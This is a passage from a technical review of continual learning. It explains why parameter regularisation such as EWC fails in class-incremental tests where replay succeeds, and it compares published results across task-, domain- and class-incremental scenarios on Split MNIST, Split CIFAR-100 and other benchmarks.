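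The example trains the new weights only against each other. An ordinary single-headed network also includes the outputs of the old classes in its loss, so training on 2s and 3s lowers the scores for 0 and 1 on the new images. This is only half of the missing comparison, because without old images in training, nothing lowers their scores for 2 and 3. The network then mostly errs by labelling old images as the newest classes.

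The missing comparison can also affect which features the network learns. In another example from Lesort and colleagues, the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough to solve both tasks, so the network can learn them without learning features that distinguish a white cat from a white dog. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) treats learning such features as a separate challenge from the bias towards recent classes.

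This argument proves that regularisation is not guaranteed to work, but it can still work if the new classes happen to score low on old images. OWM stores no images and learns each task in a space orthogonal to the others. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, it reached 95.8% on class-incremental Split MNIST but only 28.9% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

Lesort and colleagues tested their argument by training a network on three datasets in turn: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and Japanese characters, with ten classes each. When the network had to choose among all 30 classes, EWC and a similar method did about as well as plain sequential training, but when it was given the task label, they did much better. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked in both tests. However, Lesort and colleagues tuned the strength of EWC's penalty on the test with task labels and reused that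 value on the test without them, which may exaggerate the contrast.

In Bayesian terms, regularisation could in principle carry the necessary information. If all ten outputs exist from the start, the exact probability distribution over weights after the first task already rules out weights that would label a 1 as a 2. Using that distribution as the starting belief for the next task would give the same result as joint training. But computing the exact distribution is infeasible for neural networks, and the bell curve that EWC uses instead discards most of this information.

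In *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2019) tested a method that combines an approximate distribution with a small store of old images, removing each part in turn. The distribution added nothing on single-headed Split MNIST, where 40 stored digits per task did exactly as well without it. On Permuted MNIST, however, the distribution alone did well and the stored images alone did poorly. Farquhar and Gal also found that, after the first task, the distribution's uncertainty no longer separated digits the model had seen from digits it had not, which task identification requires.

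Replay puts the missing comparison into the training loss. If a training step on 2s and 3s also includes stored 1s, the loss rises whenever one of those 1s scores high as a 2. With only a few stored images, this comparison is rough. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that small memories were enough to keep old classes separable in the network's features, but the output layer needed far larger ones to use those features well. Many boundaries separate a handful of stored images perfectly, but most of them misclassify some other images from the same classes.

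Template-based methods compare classes at test time. By Bayes' rule, if all classes are equally common, the class whose model assigns an image the highest probability is also the most probable class. The generative classifier can therefore compare the results of separately trained models on a single scale. Separately trained output heads lack this shared scale. When Kim and colleagues used a small memory to rescale each head of their HAT and CSI combination to correct for this, accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks rose from 54.6% to 58.0%.

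Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that replay or templates may be necessary for learning to separate classes that do not appear together. Kim and colleagues' results count against a strict version of this hypothesis. Without storing any old images, HAT with CSI reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, against 53.7% for DER++, the strongest replay method they tested. CSI trains each task's model to reject rotated copies of its own images, which stand in for images from other tasks. The comparison is uneven because CSI also uses more elaborate training than DER++.

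### When tasks share their answers

In a domain-incremental test, the model only has to return y, so its probability for an answer is a sum over all the domains the image could come from:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c), summed over all domains c.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) derive a version of this formula for pretrained models in *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning*. Confusing two domains does harm only when their predictions for the label differ. Suppose the network again sees a 6, but the correct answer is now "first of its pair". The network gives the correct pair a probability of 0.3 and the pair 8 and 9 a probability of 0.7. If the predictions for both pairs give "first" a probability of 0.9, the final probability is also 0.9, even though the network has probably misidentified the pair. If the prediction for 8 and 9 gives "first" only 0.2, the total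 falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the network answers wrongly.

The class-incremental probability is one of the terms in this sum, so with the same underlying probabilities, the domain-incremental answer is at least as probable as the class-incremental one. The network also never has to tell a 0 from a 2, so there is no missing comparison. These points suggest that regularisation is more likely to work here than in class-incremental learning.

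Domain-incremental networks have a different problem because every domain shares the same outputs. Training on 2s and 3s directly changes the two outputs that 0 and 1 also use, whereas in a task-incremental network it doesn't change the head for 0 and 1. Preserving old performance therefore requires one set of weights that works for every domain, which may be hard to find when similar-looking images have opposite labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that features lost old information to about the same degree in domain-incremental training as in class-incremental training, although class-incremental learning is usually assumed to be harder.

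Inferring the domain helps most when the domains conflict, because the model can then use separate components for each one. S-Prompt, one of the methods Wang and colleagues examined, works this way. It keeps a large pretrained network frozen, learns a small set of extra inputs (a prompt) and an output head for each domain, and selects the domain whose typical features are closest to those of the test image. When domains agree, as with the same objects photographed indoors and outdoors, using separate components leaves each with less training data, and the model may choose the wrong one. Van de Ven and colleagues note that identifying the domain first is possible but not always efficient.

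### What a model scores if it knows only the last task

The scenarios also give different scores for the same amount of forgetting. Suppose a network has learned the last pair of digits in Split MNIST perfectly and knows nothing about the other four. Its class-incremental average is 20%, as explained earlier, because it gets every image from the other pairs wrong. In the domain-incremental test, it chooses between two answers for those images and is right half the time by chance, so it averages (4 × 50 + 100)/5 = 60%.

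Plain sequential training comes close to both values. Van de Ven and colleagues measured 19.89% in the class-incremental test and 60.13% in the domain-incremental test. Van de Ven and Tolias had earlier measured 19.90% and 59.21%.

Results varied much more between runs in the domain-incremental test than in the class-incremental test. The standard errors over 20 runs were 1.66 and 0.02 points, which correspond to standard deviations of about 7 and 0.1 points. A class-incremental network gets almost every old image wrong, whatever the order of the digits. A domain-incremental network may do well on an old pair if its digits resemble those with the same label in the last pair, and worse than chance if they resemble those with the opposite label. Because the experimenters drew the pairs at random, these effects should roughly cancel out over many runs.

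The same reasoning fails for task-incremental learning. Guessing on the four old pairs would again give 60%, but sequential training scored 84.32%. The old heads keep their weights, and enough of the features they rely on survive for the heads to remain useful. A method's task-incremental score therefore includes some accuracy that sequential training would have achieved without it.

For T equally large tasks with K classes each, a network that has mastered only the last task scores 1/T in the class-incremental test and (1/T) · [1 + (T − 1)/K] in the domain-incremental test. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes, this gives 10% and 19%. Plain sequential training scores somewhat less, 7.71% and 18.42%, because the network does not master even the last task. These baselines matter when comparing scores across scenarios. EWC's score on domain-incremental Split MNIST (63.03%) is about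 three times its score on the class-incremental version (20.64%), but both are within three points of plain sequential training.

### A rough index of task identification

Dividing a method's class-incremental accuracy by its task-incremental accuracy gives a rough idea of how well it identifies tasks. Using the scores of van de Ven and colleagues on Split CIFAR-100:

| Method | Class-incremental accuracy | Task-incremental accuracy | Ratio |
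|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 8.24% | 76.34% | 11% |
| Experience replay (ER) | 37.57% | 76.43% | 49% |
| Joint training | 49.78% | 78.78% | 63% |

EWC and ER perform almost equally when the task label is available, so nearly all of the difference between them appears when the model has to identify the task. EWC's ratio is close to the 10% a network would get by always choosing the last of ten tasks. Joint training reaches only 63%, which is a fairer standard for ER than 100%.

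These ratios are only illustrative, because each pair of scores comes from two separately trained networks. If both scores came from the same network, every image it classified correctly among all 100 classes would also be correct among the ten classes of the image's own task. The ratio would then be exactly the share of images classified correctly within their task for which the correct class also scores higher than every class from the other tasks.

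Kim and colleagues come closer to this ideal. They apparently trained HAT once, with separate heads, and got its class-incremental answers by comparing the outputs of all the heads. HAT's ratio is 41.1/84.0, or 49%, and CSI raises it to 69%. Plain HAT stores no images and has no mechanism for comparing tasks, yet its ratio is far above EWC's. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that EWC's 11% is due partly to single-headed training, which lowers the outputs of old classes, and partly to a lack of information about which task is which.

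### Limits on memory

A separate line of theory concerns what any continual learner would need to avoid forgetting. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from a pass-or-fail criterion, such as an error below some threshold on a task. Each task has a set of weight settings that pass. An optimal learner must always choose weights in the overlap of the sets for all the tasks so far.

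They show that finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether two of these sets overlap. Even for a simple linear model with a limit on its prediction error, the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The learner also needs "perfect memory", meaning that it must be able to reconstruct at least one solution from every group of equivalent solutions that is still possible, because future tasks could rule out almost any of the remaining solutions. The learner has to remember viable weights, not necessarily old images.

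Knoblauch and colleagues take their result as an explanation for why replay outperforms regularisation. The result gives this some support, since storing examples is a practical way to approximate the set of solutions that still work. But the theorem concerns worst cases in which almost any task may come next, and they state that it also applies to models that receive the task label, so it cannot by itself explain why EWC succeeds in one scenario and fails in another. With a task label, using a separate network for each task avoids the difficulty, because each task constrains only its own weights and the sets of solutions that work for each task always overlap. However, the number of weights then grows with the number of tasks.

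*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on memory for a setting closer to the domain-incremental case. The learner must produce a single yes-or-no predictor whose error is at most ε on each of k data distributions, one per task. In the worst case it needs memory on the order of kdb/ε bits, where d measures the complexity of the predictors and b is the number of bits in one input, so doubling the number of tasks or halving the permitted error doubles the memory required. Going through the sequence of tasks several times can reduce this considerably, but most continual learning protocols do not allow it.

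*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) states in its "impossibility triangle" that a learner cannot combine zero forgetting, updates that use only the current weights and data, and a fixed number of weights. EWC, SI and LwF accept some forgetting, replay reuses old data, and methods that add a new network for each task keep increasing the number of weights. A network that never changes its weights meets all three conditions as worded, so the result can only apply to learners that learn each task.

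*Context Channel Capacity* presents hypernetworks, which generate another network's weights from a description of the current task, as a solution to this problem. That description is available in a task-incremental test, but in a class-incremental test the model must first work out which task it faces, and the problem returns. Kim and colleagues measured 30.2% accuracy for a hypernetwork method on class-incremental CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. This was well below the replay methods, although the hypernetwork method used a different architecture.

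### Pretrained models and the size of the effects

None of these arguments shows how large the differences between methods will be. The decomposition holds whether a model's accuracy is 20% or 90%, and the memory bounds describe worst cases that may never occur with ordinary photographs. Some recent work calculates numerical guarantees for particular trained models. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) obtained especially tight error bounds in task-incremental tests, where separate heads already limit forgetting, and looser ones on harder splits. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) derived bounds for replay that depend on memory size and the amount of current data. Such bounds limit the error of a given learner but do not predict which of two methods will score higher.

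Lanzillotta and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of what happens inside the network in all three scenarios. They model a network after long training, when the features of each class have contracted around their average. In class-incremental learning without replay, old classes are absent from the loss. The network soon represents their images like images from tasks it has not yet been trained on, which fits the link that Kim and colleagues drew to out-of-distribution detection. Separate heads prevent the old output weights from degenerating in this way, and in domain-incremental learning every output stays in use. The model does not cover the early phase of training on a new task, when much of the forgetting probably begins.

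In their experiments, the pretrained networks lost almost none of the information in their features, even with very little replay, and the remaining errors came mainly from the output layer. Arguments that networks trained from scratch never needed to learn certain features are therefore weaker when pretraining has already supplied those features.

Wang and colleagues found a related effect in class-incremental tests of pretrained image models. A variant of S-Prompt with a single shared head selected the correct task's prompt for fewer than 40% of images, yet it classified many of the others correctly because the wrong prompt changed the features only slightly. The version with separate heads did much worse, because every wrong choice of task also excluded the correct class. These results are consistent with the decomposition, since a correct class always implies a correct task. But the accuracy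 of an explicit task-selection step can badly underestimate how well the whole model identifies tasks.

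## Comparisons that run the same data under three scenarios

Theory predicts that parameter regularisation will do badly when the model has to work out which task an input belongs to, but not how badly. Three studies measured this by running the same methods on the same images in all three scenarios. Each study kept the hidden layers and training schedule the same across scenarios, but changed the output layer and the problem the network had to solve.

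### Design of the three studies

Hsu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on Split MNIST, going through each task's images four times, and repeated every experiment ten times. They also equalised memory across methods. SI and online EWC (a variant of EWC that keeps one running penalty instead of one per task) store an old value and an importance for every weight, about 1.14 million numbers for this network. The same space holds about 1,100 images, so they gave replay a buffer of that size. In a second version, they stored each pixel less precisely, which made room for 4,400 images.

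In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias used the same layer sizes but trained roughly five times as long on each task and ran every experiment 20 times. Both studies also covered Permuted MNIST, with ten tasks and hidden layers of 1,000 units. The studies are not fully independent, because Hsu and colleagues took their figures for LwF and deep generative replay (DGR) from a 2018 paper by van de Ven and Tolias.

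The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues repeated Split MNIST with more methods and replaced Permuted MNIST with Split CIFAR-100. It used 20 runs for Split MNIST and 10 for Split CIFAR-100. The added methods included brain-inspired replay (BI-R), a form of generative replay. On Split CIFAR-100, BI-R generates the network's internal features instead of whole images. The table gives the mean final accuracy in per cent.

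| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training (lower target) | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Joint training (upper target) | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
| XdG | 99.10 | – | – | 69.86 | – | – |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
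| SI | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 | 74.84 | 22.58 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| FROMP | 99.12 | 84.86 | 77.38 | – | – | – |
| DGR | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| BI-R | 99.61 | 97.26 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 30.26 | 25.81 |
| ER | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| A-GEM | 98.54 | 87.67 | 65.10 | 73.30 | 20.51 | 20.38 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.82 | – | – | 46.83 |
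| iCaRL | – | – | 92.49 | – | – | 37.83 |

On Split CIFAR-100, all standard errors are below 0.6 points except the one for A-GEM's class-incremental score, which is 1.45. On Split MNIST, they reach 1.66 points in the domain-incremental column and 3.64 for A-GEM's class-incremental score.

### The collapse of parameter regularisation

EWC's accuracy on Split MNIST falls from 99.06% in the task-incremental test to 63.03% in the domain-incremental test and 20.64% in the class-incremental test. Part of this fall has nothing to do with EWC, since plain sequential training also scores less in each successive test. A fairer measure is the share of the distance between the lower and upper targets that a method covers. In the task-incremental test, the targets are 84.32% and 99.67%, and EWC covers 14.74 of the 15.35 points between them, or 96%. The same calculation for three methods gives:

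| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 96% | 8% | 1% | 86% | 11% | 1% |
| LwF | 100% | 29% | 3% | 99% | 39% | 42% |
| ER | 96% | 87% | 88% | 86% | 72% | 71% |

EWC and ER do equally well by this measure when the network receives the task label. Without the label, ER still covers most of the distance on both datasets, but EWC covers very little.

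The other two studies found the same collapse on Split MNIST. EWC scored 98.64%, 63.95% and 20.01% in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, and 97.70%, 58.85% and 19.80% in Hsu and colleagues'. Replay with 1,100 stored images scored 99.40%, 95.16% and 90.78% in Hsu and colleagues' study. SI scored close to EWC in both studies.

Functional regularisation is less predictable. LwF fails almost completely on class-incremental Split MNIST but covers 42% of the distance on Split CIFAR-100. FROMP, which uses stored images, reached 77.38% on class-incremental Split MNIST, while LwF, which stores no images, reached 21.89%.

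The domain-incremental test is also not always the easier of the two tests without task labels. On Split CIFAR-100, LwF and ER cover about the same share of the distance in both. Joint training scores slightly lower in the domain-incremental version (46.85%) than in the class-incremental version (49.78%), although the domain-incremental version has only 10 possible answers instead of 100. A likely reason is that each of the ten outputs has to cover ten unrelated kinds of object, one from each task.

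One weakness of this measure is that the lower target for task-incremental Split MNIST varies between studies. It was 84.32% in 2022, 87.19% in 2019 and 93.46% in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues, who trained for a shorter time. All three figures come from networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not, Hsu and colleagues found that sequential training with no protection against forgetting reached 97.98%, slightly more than EWC with Adam. The class-incremental lower target stayed between 19.4% and 19.9% throughout, so EWC's failure there is a firmer result than its success in the task-incremental test.

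### Changes in the order of methods

A method that does reasonably well in every scenario can also rank above another method in one scenario and below it in the others. On Split CIFAR-100, LwF beats ER 78.59% to 76.43% in the task-incremental test, but loses 29.45% to 39.00% in the domain-incremental test and 25.57% to 37.57% in the class-incremental test. Even the smallest of these gaps is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

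Seven methods ran in all three scenarios on this dataset, which gives 21 pairs to compare. Six pairs change order between the task- and class-incremental tests. In the class-incremental test, ER overtakes both LwF and BI-R, while A-GEM and DGR each overtake EWC and SI. DGR's gain means little, since it scores only 9.67% there. A-GEM gains more, moving from three points behind EWC to twelve points ahead.

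The best method also differs between the scenarios. On Split CIFAR-100, BI-R scores highest in the task-incremental scenario, ER in the domain-incremental scenario, and the generative classifier in the class-incremental scenario. On Split MNIST, BI-R scores highest in all three, but its task-incremental lead is negligible. All the methods score between 98.54% and 99.61% in that scenario, so it is hardly useful for ranking them.

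Hsu and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own experiments. Memory aware synapses (MAS), another parameter regularisation method, beat gradient episodic memory (GEM) on task-incremental Split MNIST by 99.22% to 98.42%. On the class-incremental version, MAS scored 19.52% and GEM 92.20%.

LwF's two-point lead over ER in the task-incremental test is less secure than ER's twelve-point lead in the class-incremental test. Van de Ven and colleagues substantially improved LwF's results on Split CIFAR-100 by giving its distillation term less weight than in an earlier study. Their initial experiments suggested that giving replayed images less weight would also help several replay methods on this dataset, but somewhat worsen their results on Split MNIST. Better tuning of ER might therefore erase LwF's lead in the task-incremental test, while LwF would need a much larger improvement to catch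 up in the class-incremental test.

### Methods with scores in only one scenario

Four of the twelve methods in the 2022 comparison have scores in only one scenario. Two of these, XdG and separate networks, need the task identity, so they ran only in the task-incremental scenario.

Van de Ven and colleagues tested the template-based methods, iCaRL and the generative classifier, only in the class-incremental scenario. They say that both methods could in theory handle all three scenarios, but that the specific advantage of templates, learning each class separately, applies only to class-incremental learning. Van de Ven and Tolias had restricted iCaRL for a more technical reason. On the current task's images, iCaRL trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs for all previous classes, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. They state that this set-up suits only the class-incremental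 scenario. They could still test iCaRL's two main ingredients, replay and classification by the nearest class average, in every scenario.

These choices affect what a ranking can show. The generative classifier scores nine points higher than any other method on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, but this study does not show whether it would also do well with task labels. XdG has no class-incremental score because it cannot run in that scenario without help. A dash in a results table can therefore mean that a method was not tested or that it could not run, and an average over the available scores would hide both kinds of gap.

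### Large differences within one scenario

A method's score depends on the benchmark as well as the scenario. In the 2019 study by van de Ven and Tolias, SI averaged 95.33% on Permuted MNIST and 65.36% on Split MNIST, both in the domain-incremental scenario. SI scored lower on Split MNIST even though random guessing is more accurate there, with two possible answers instead of ten.

The order of methods changes too:

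| Method | Permuted MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 78.51% | 59.21% |
| EWC | 94.31% | 63.95% |
| SI | 95.33% | 65.36% |
| LwF | 72.64% | 71.50% |
| DGR | 95.09% | 95.72% |

LwF beats SI by six points on Split MNIST but loses to it by almost 23 on Permuted MNIST, where LwF does worse than sequential training. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute this to the random permutations, because they leave the images of different tasks uncorrelated, which is when LwF protects old tasks least. The two benchmarks also differ in number of tasks, network size and training length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the permutations. Many researchers consider the permutations an artificial kind of change.

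Hsu and colleagues found an even larger difference while keeping both the scenario and the images fixed. In their usual class-incremental test, the network gains new output units as new classes arrive. In a variant, all the units exist from the start and enter the loss during every task. The only extra information this gives the network is the total number of classes.

| Method | Permuted MNIST, units added as classes arrive | Permuted MNIST, all units from the start |
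|---|---|---|
| Sequential training with Adam | 14.02% | 42.32% |
| EWC | 26.32% | 91.95% |
| Online EWC | 42.58% | 86.57% |
| SI | 58.52% | 79.36% |
| MAS | 50.81% | 73.82% |
| Replay | 96.25% | 96.24% |

In the variant, EWC goes from the worst of the four regularisation methods to the best, while replay is unaffected. An output unit for a future class first learns to give low scores to images from earlier tasks, and EWC can then protect the weights responsible. This may supply part of the comparison between old and new classes that regularisation otherwise lacks.

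The same change made almost no difference on Split MNIST, where EWC scored 19.80% and 19.76% under the two options. Van de Ven and colleagues also found little difference between them in their 2022 experiments and kept all units active throughout. EWC's collapse therefore depends on more than whether the scenario is class-incremental, since it can nearly disappear on one benchmark and remain complete on another.

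### The separate-networks baseline

Separate networks for each task cannot forget, so van de Ven and colleagues tested how accurate they are when together they use no more weights than one ordinary network. On Split CIFAR-100, each task had its own two hidden layers of 400 units instead of the usual 2,000, and all the tasks shared the frozen early layers.

The separate networks averaged 76.83%. Their lead over ER (76.43%) and EWC (76.34%) is small enough to be due to chance, but they did clearly better than SI, A-GEM, DGR and XdG. Only LwF and BI-R clearly beat them. On Split MNIST, separate networks with 100 units per layer reached 99.57%, and no method beat them by more than 0.04 points.

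EWC looks like a large success compared with plain sequential training, which scores 61.43% on Split CIFAR-100, but it does no better than separate networks, which simply divide the weights among the tasks. To beat this baseline, a method has to use what it learns in one task to improve another, which separate networks cannot do. In the 2022 paper, van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the standard for success in task-incremental tests is often too low. This would also explain why some researchers consider the scenario easy.

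On Split CIFAR-100, methods have little room to improve on the better baseline, because joint training reaches only 78.78%. A task-incremental test can therefore fail to distinguish good methods even when it includes the right baseline.

In the paper's supplement, van de Ven and colleagues call separate networks an "important but often overlooked baseline", but note that they scale poorly and rule out transfer between tasks. Dividing a fixed budget equally among the networks also requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. The frozen layers probably helped on Split CIFAR-100, since they gave each small network useful features that it would otherwise have had to learn from its own 5,000 images. Transfer between tasks could matter more for networks trained from scratch.

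### Limits of the evidence

The networks in all three studies are small. The largest has five convolutional layers (which apply the same pattern detectors across an image) followed by two ordinary hidden layers, and only the ordinary layers and the output layer learn during the test. van de Ven and colleagues report that freezing the early layers gave similar or better results for every method, but freezing could still have changed how the methods ranked. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) varied how many layers could learn while keeping the test task-incremental. It compared online EWC, LwF, SI, GEM and dark experience replay (DER), a replay method that stores the network's earlier outputs along with the images. Their ranking depended strongly on how many layers could learn, on all five datasets and over 11 random task orders.

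Memory was also unequal in the 2022 comparison. The limit of 100 stored images per class was less than 2% of the training images on Split MNIST but 20% on Split CIFAR-100, while EWC, SI and LwF stored no images. This may explain part of ER's lead on Split CIFAR-100, but not EWC's failure. With equal memory, Hsu and colleagues still measured 90.78% accuracy for replay and 19.77% for online EWC on class-incremental Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias found that replay beat every regularisation method in the class-incremental tests on both of their benchmarks, even with only one stored image per class.

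Methods with generative models used up to three times as many parameters as the others. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that comparing them with methods that store images can be arbitrary, because the result depends on the buffer size and the type of generative model. A better comparison is between BI-R and the generative classifier, which both model features on Split CIFAR-100. In the class-incremental test, the generative classifier scored 46.83% and BI-R scored 25.81%, so how a method uses its generative model also matters.

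EWC's high task-incremental scores depend on careful tuning. Several earlier studies reported much weaker results for it on task-incremental Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias searched a far wider range of penalty strengths and selected values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. Telling two digits apart is so easy that EWC's importance estimates are tiny by the end of training. The penalty is therefore effective only with a very large multiplier.

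Hsu and colleagues also built a task-incremental sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets. With a convolutional network, online EWC finished at 79.63% with the best penalty strength but only 54.61% with the worst. Sequential training with Adam reached 60.70%. With Adagrad, which takes smaller steps for weights that have already changed a lot, it reached 73.51% without any tuning.

Both the 2019 and the 2022 studies used the test images for tuning. This favors methods with a setting to tune, including EWC and SI, which makes their failure in the class-incremental tests more convincing. The tuning also breaks a basic rule of continual learning, because it requires data from every task at once.

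Part of EWC's poor record comes from how researchers compute its importance estimates. Liu and Chang report that their corrected version beat EWC and its variants in every class-incremental setting they tried without stored images. But better estimates alone do not seem to solve the problem. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) trained a network small enough that they could compute the full Fisher information, including the interactions between weights that EWC ignores. Even with this more exact penalty, the loss over all classes fell and then rose again on a class-incremental version of Split MNIST with two tasks.

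### Comparisons from 2026

In the same study, de Haan and colleagues tested whether the collapse persists when a network starts with good features. They froze a pretrained ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained only one hidden layer and the output layer on top of it. They tuned each method separately for each setting and averaged the results over five runs. Split CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Split Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

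| Method | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, class | Tiny-ImageNet, task | Tiny-ImageNet, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 95.5% | 19.6% | 28.0% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 95.5% | 20.9% | 34.2% | 4.6% |
| SI | 92.6% | 19.8% | 35.5% | 4.7% |
| EFC | 96.2% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 8.8% |
| DER++ | 95.4% | 62.3% | 39.0% | 10.5% |
| Joint training | 98.3% | 92.2% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

On Split CIFAR-10, EWC and DER++ (a version of DER, here storing 200 images) are tied when the network receives the task label and 41 points apart when it does not. The collapse therefore occurs with pretrained features too. However, EWC's 95.5% with the label does not show that it prevents forgetting, because sequential training scores the same. On Split Tiny-ImageNet, EWC closes only about 11% of the gap between the targets even in the task-incremental test, so regularisation does not always work well when the label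 is available.

Equilibrium Fisher Control (EFC), the new method in the study, is a partial exception to the collapse. It turns EWC's penalty into a signal that acts on the network's units while they process each new image. The network settles into a balance between learning the new image and preserving what it learned before, and only then do its weights change. EFC reaches about 50% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 without storing images, more than twice EWC's score. It trails DER++ by 12 points, and finding the balance for every image makes training much slower.

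In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) divided 54 types of radar waveform into ten tasks and trained a one-dimensional version of ResNet18 on them. They ran 18 methods in the task-incremental setting and 15 in the class-incremental setting, six times each. They scored the methods by F1, which combines how many of a class's signals the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

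Plain replay closed 77% to 88% of the gap between sequential and joint training in the task-incremental setting, but only 46% to 55% in the class-incremental setting. The drop was steeper than on Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison, perhaps because the buffer held little more than 1% of the training data. Methods that keep old data led in both settings. With task labels and five passes over each task, LwF scored 67.0, the better replay variant 67.3, and EWC 59.3. As in 2022, regularisation was most competitive when the model received the task label.

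Rabie and colleagues also report how well a model does when it trains on one task alone for five passes. The average of these scores, weighted by each task's number of classes, is 78.5. This is higher than the scores for joint training (73.0), their improved version of GEM (74.2), and the original GEM (68.7), which was the best existing method in the task-incremental setting. The comparison favors separate models because each of the ten is full-sized. Still, someone with enough storage and a reliable task label would score higher by keeping ten models than by using any continual learning method in the study.

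They also ran iCaRL with task labels, which fills one of the gaps in the 2022 table. iCaRL scored 42.9 against EWC's 51.3 after a single pass over each task, but 61.1 against EWC's 59.3 after five passes. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) also tests iCaRL in both the task- and class-incremental scenarios, along with LwF, DER, DER++ and CODA-Prompt, a method that learns prompts for a pretrained model.

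None of these 2026 studies runs the same methods in all three scenarios, and the domain-incremental one is usually missing. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) does include it, using CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. In class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the new method is compared with EWC, DER, iCaRL and two others. In the domain-incremental test, on 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, it is compared with CaSSLe instead. The results can show whether the new method performs best in each scenario, but not whether EWC or iCaRL would rank differently from one scenario to another.

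## Experiments that change one condition of the test

Moving from a task-incremental to a class-incremental test changes the output layer, the training loss and the set of possible answers at once. Farquhar and Gal tried to separate these changes in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018, revised 2019). They relaxed the conditions of a demanding test in turn to find out which relaxations made weak methods look strong.

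### Five conditions for a test

Farquhar and Gal propose five conditions, or "desiderata", for tests and ask researchers to state when a test breaks one. Their running example is a Mars rover that must learn to drive on new ground without forgetting how to drive on the old.

1. Later inputs resemble earlier ones closely enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes new for old. New ground looks a lot like old ground, and nobody rewires the rover's sensors at random between the two.
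2. All tasks share one output head, just as the rover drives the same motors everywhere.
3. The model gets no task label at test time. A rover that could reliably tell rock from dust could keep a separate driving policy for each and might not need continual learning.
4. The model cannot freely retrain on old tasks, since the rover would have to drive back to them first.
5. There are more than two tasks.

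Single-headed Split MNIST, with all ten digits as possible answers, is the simplest test that meets all five criteria. Farquhar and Gal ran five methods on it. The first, variational continual learning (VCL), is a Bayesian relative of EWC that keeps a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and uses the distribution learned after one task as the prior for the next. The second is a version of VCL that also sets aside 40 images from each task and trains on them just before each test. The third keeps the 40 images but resets the prior for every task. The fourth is EWC. The fifth, variational generative replay (VGR), trains image generators on the old digits and mixes 6,000 generated images per digit into later training.

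VCL without stored digits and EWC ended up classifying only the latest pair of digits correctly, while VGR reached about 96% accuracy. The two versions of VCL with stored digits scored between these, and their accuracy came entirely from the stored digits. Testing on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) instead of digits lowered the scores but did not change the order of the methods.

### Hiding outputs at test time

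When Farquhar and Gal gave each pair of digits its own output head, all five methods did well and the large differences between them vanished. But separate heads change both the training and the test. For VCL, each head trains separately, and the test has two possible answers instead of ten.

In a further experiment, Farquhar and Gal isolated the second change. They trained the networks exactly as in the single-headed test, but at test time they set the outputs for all digits outside the image's own pair to zero and took the more probable of the remaining two. This change alone removed the gap between regularisation and replay, on both the digits and the clothing.

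Networks trained with EWC or VCL can therefore fail the ten-way test and still distinguish the digits within each old task. Such a network may classify a 1 as a 7 because it was trained on 7s more recently, yet still give 1 a higher probability than 0. The masking experiment is the most direct evidence for the theoretical argument that regularisation preserves decisions within a task but not comparisons between tasks. It also shows that masking can make a failed method succeed without any retraining.

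Farquhar and Gal did not include plain sequential training in their experiment. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, a network with no protection against forgetting still scored well above chance on Split MNIST when it was given task labels. Part of the success of EWC and VCL with masked outputs may therefore come from how easy it is to choose between two classes, rather than from the methods themselves.

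### Why permuted pixels make forgetting easier to avoid

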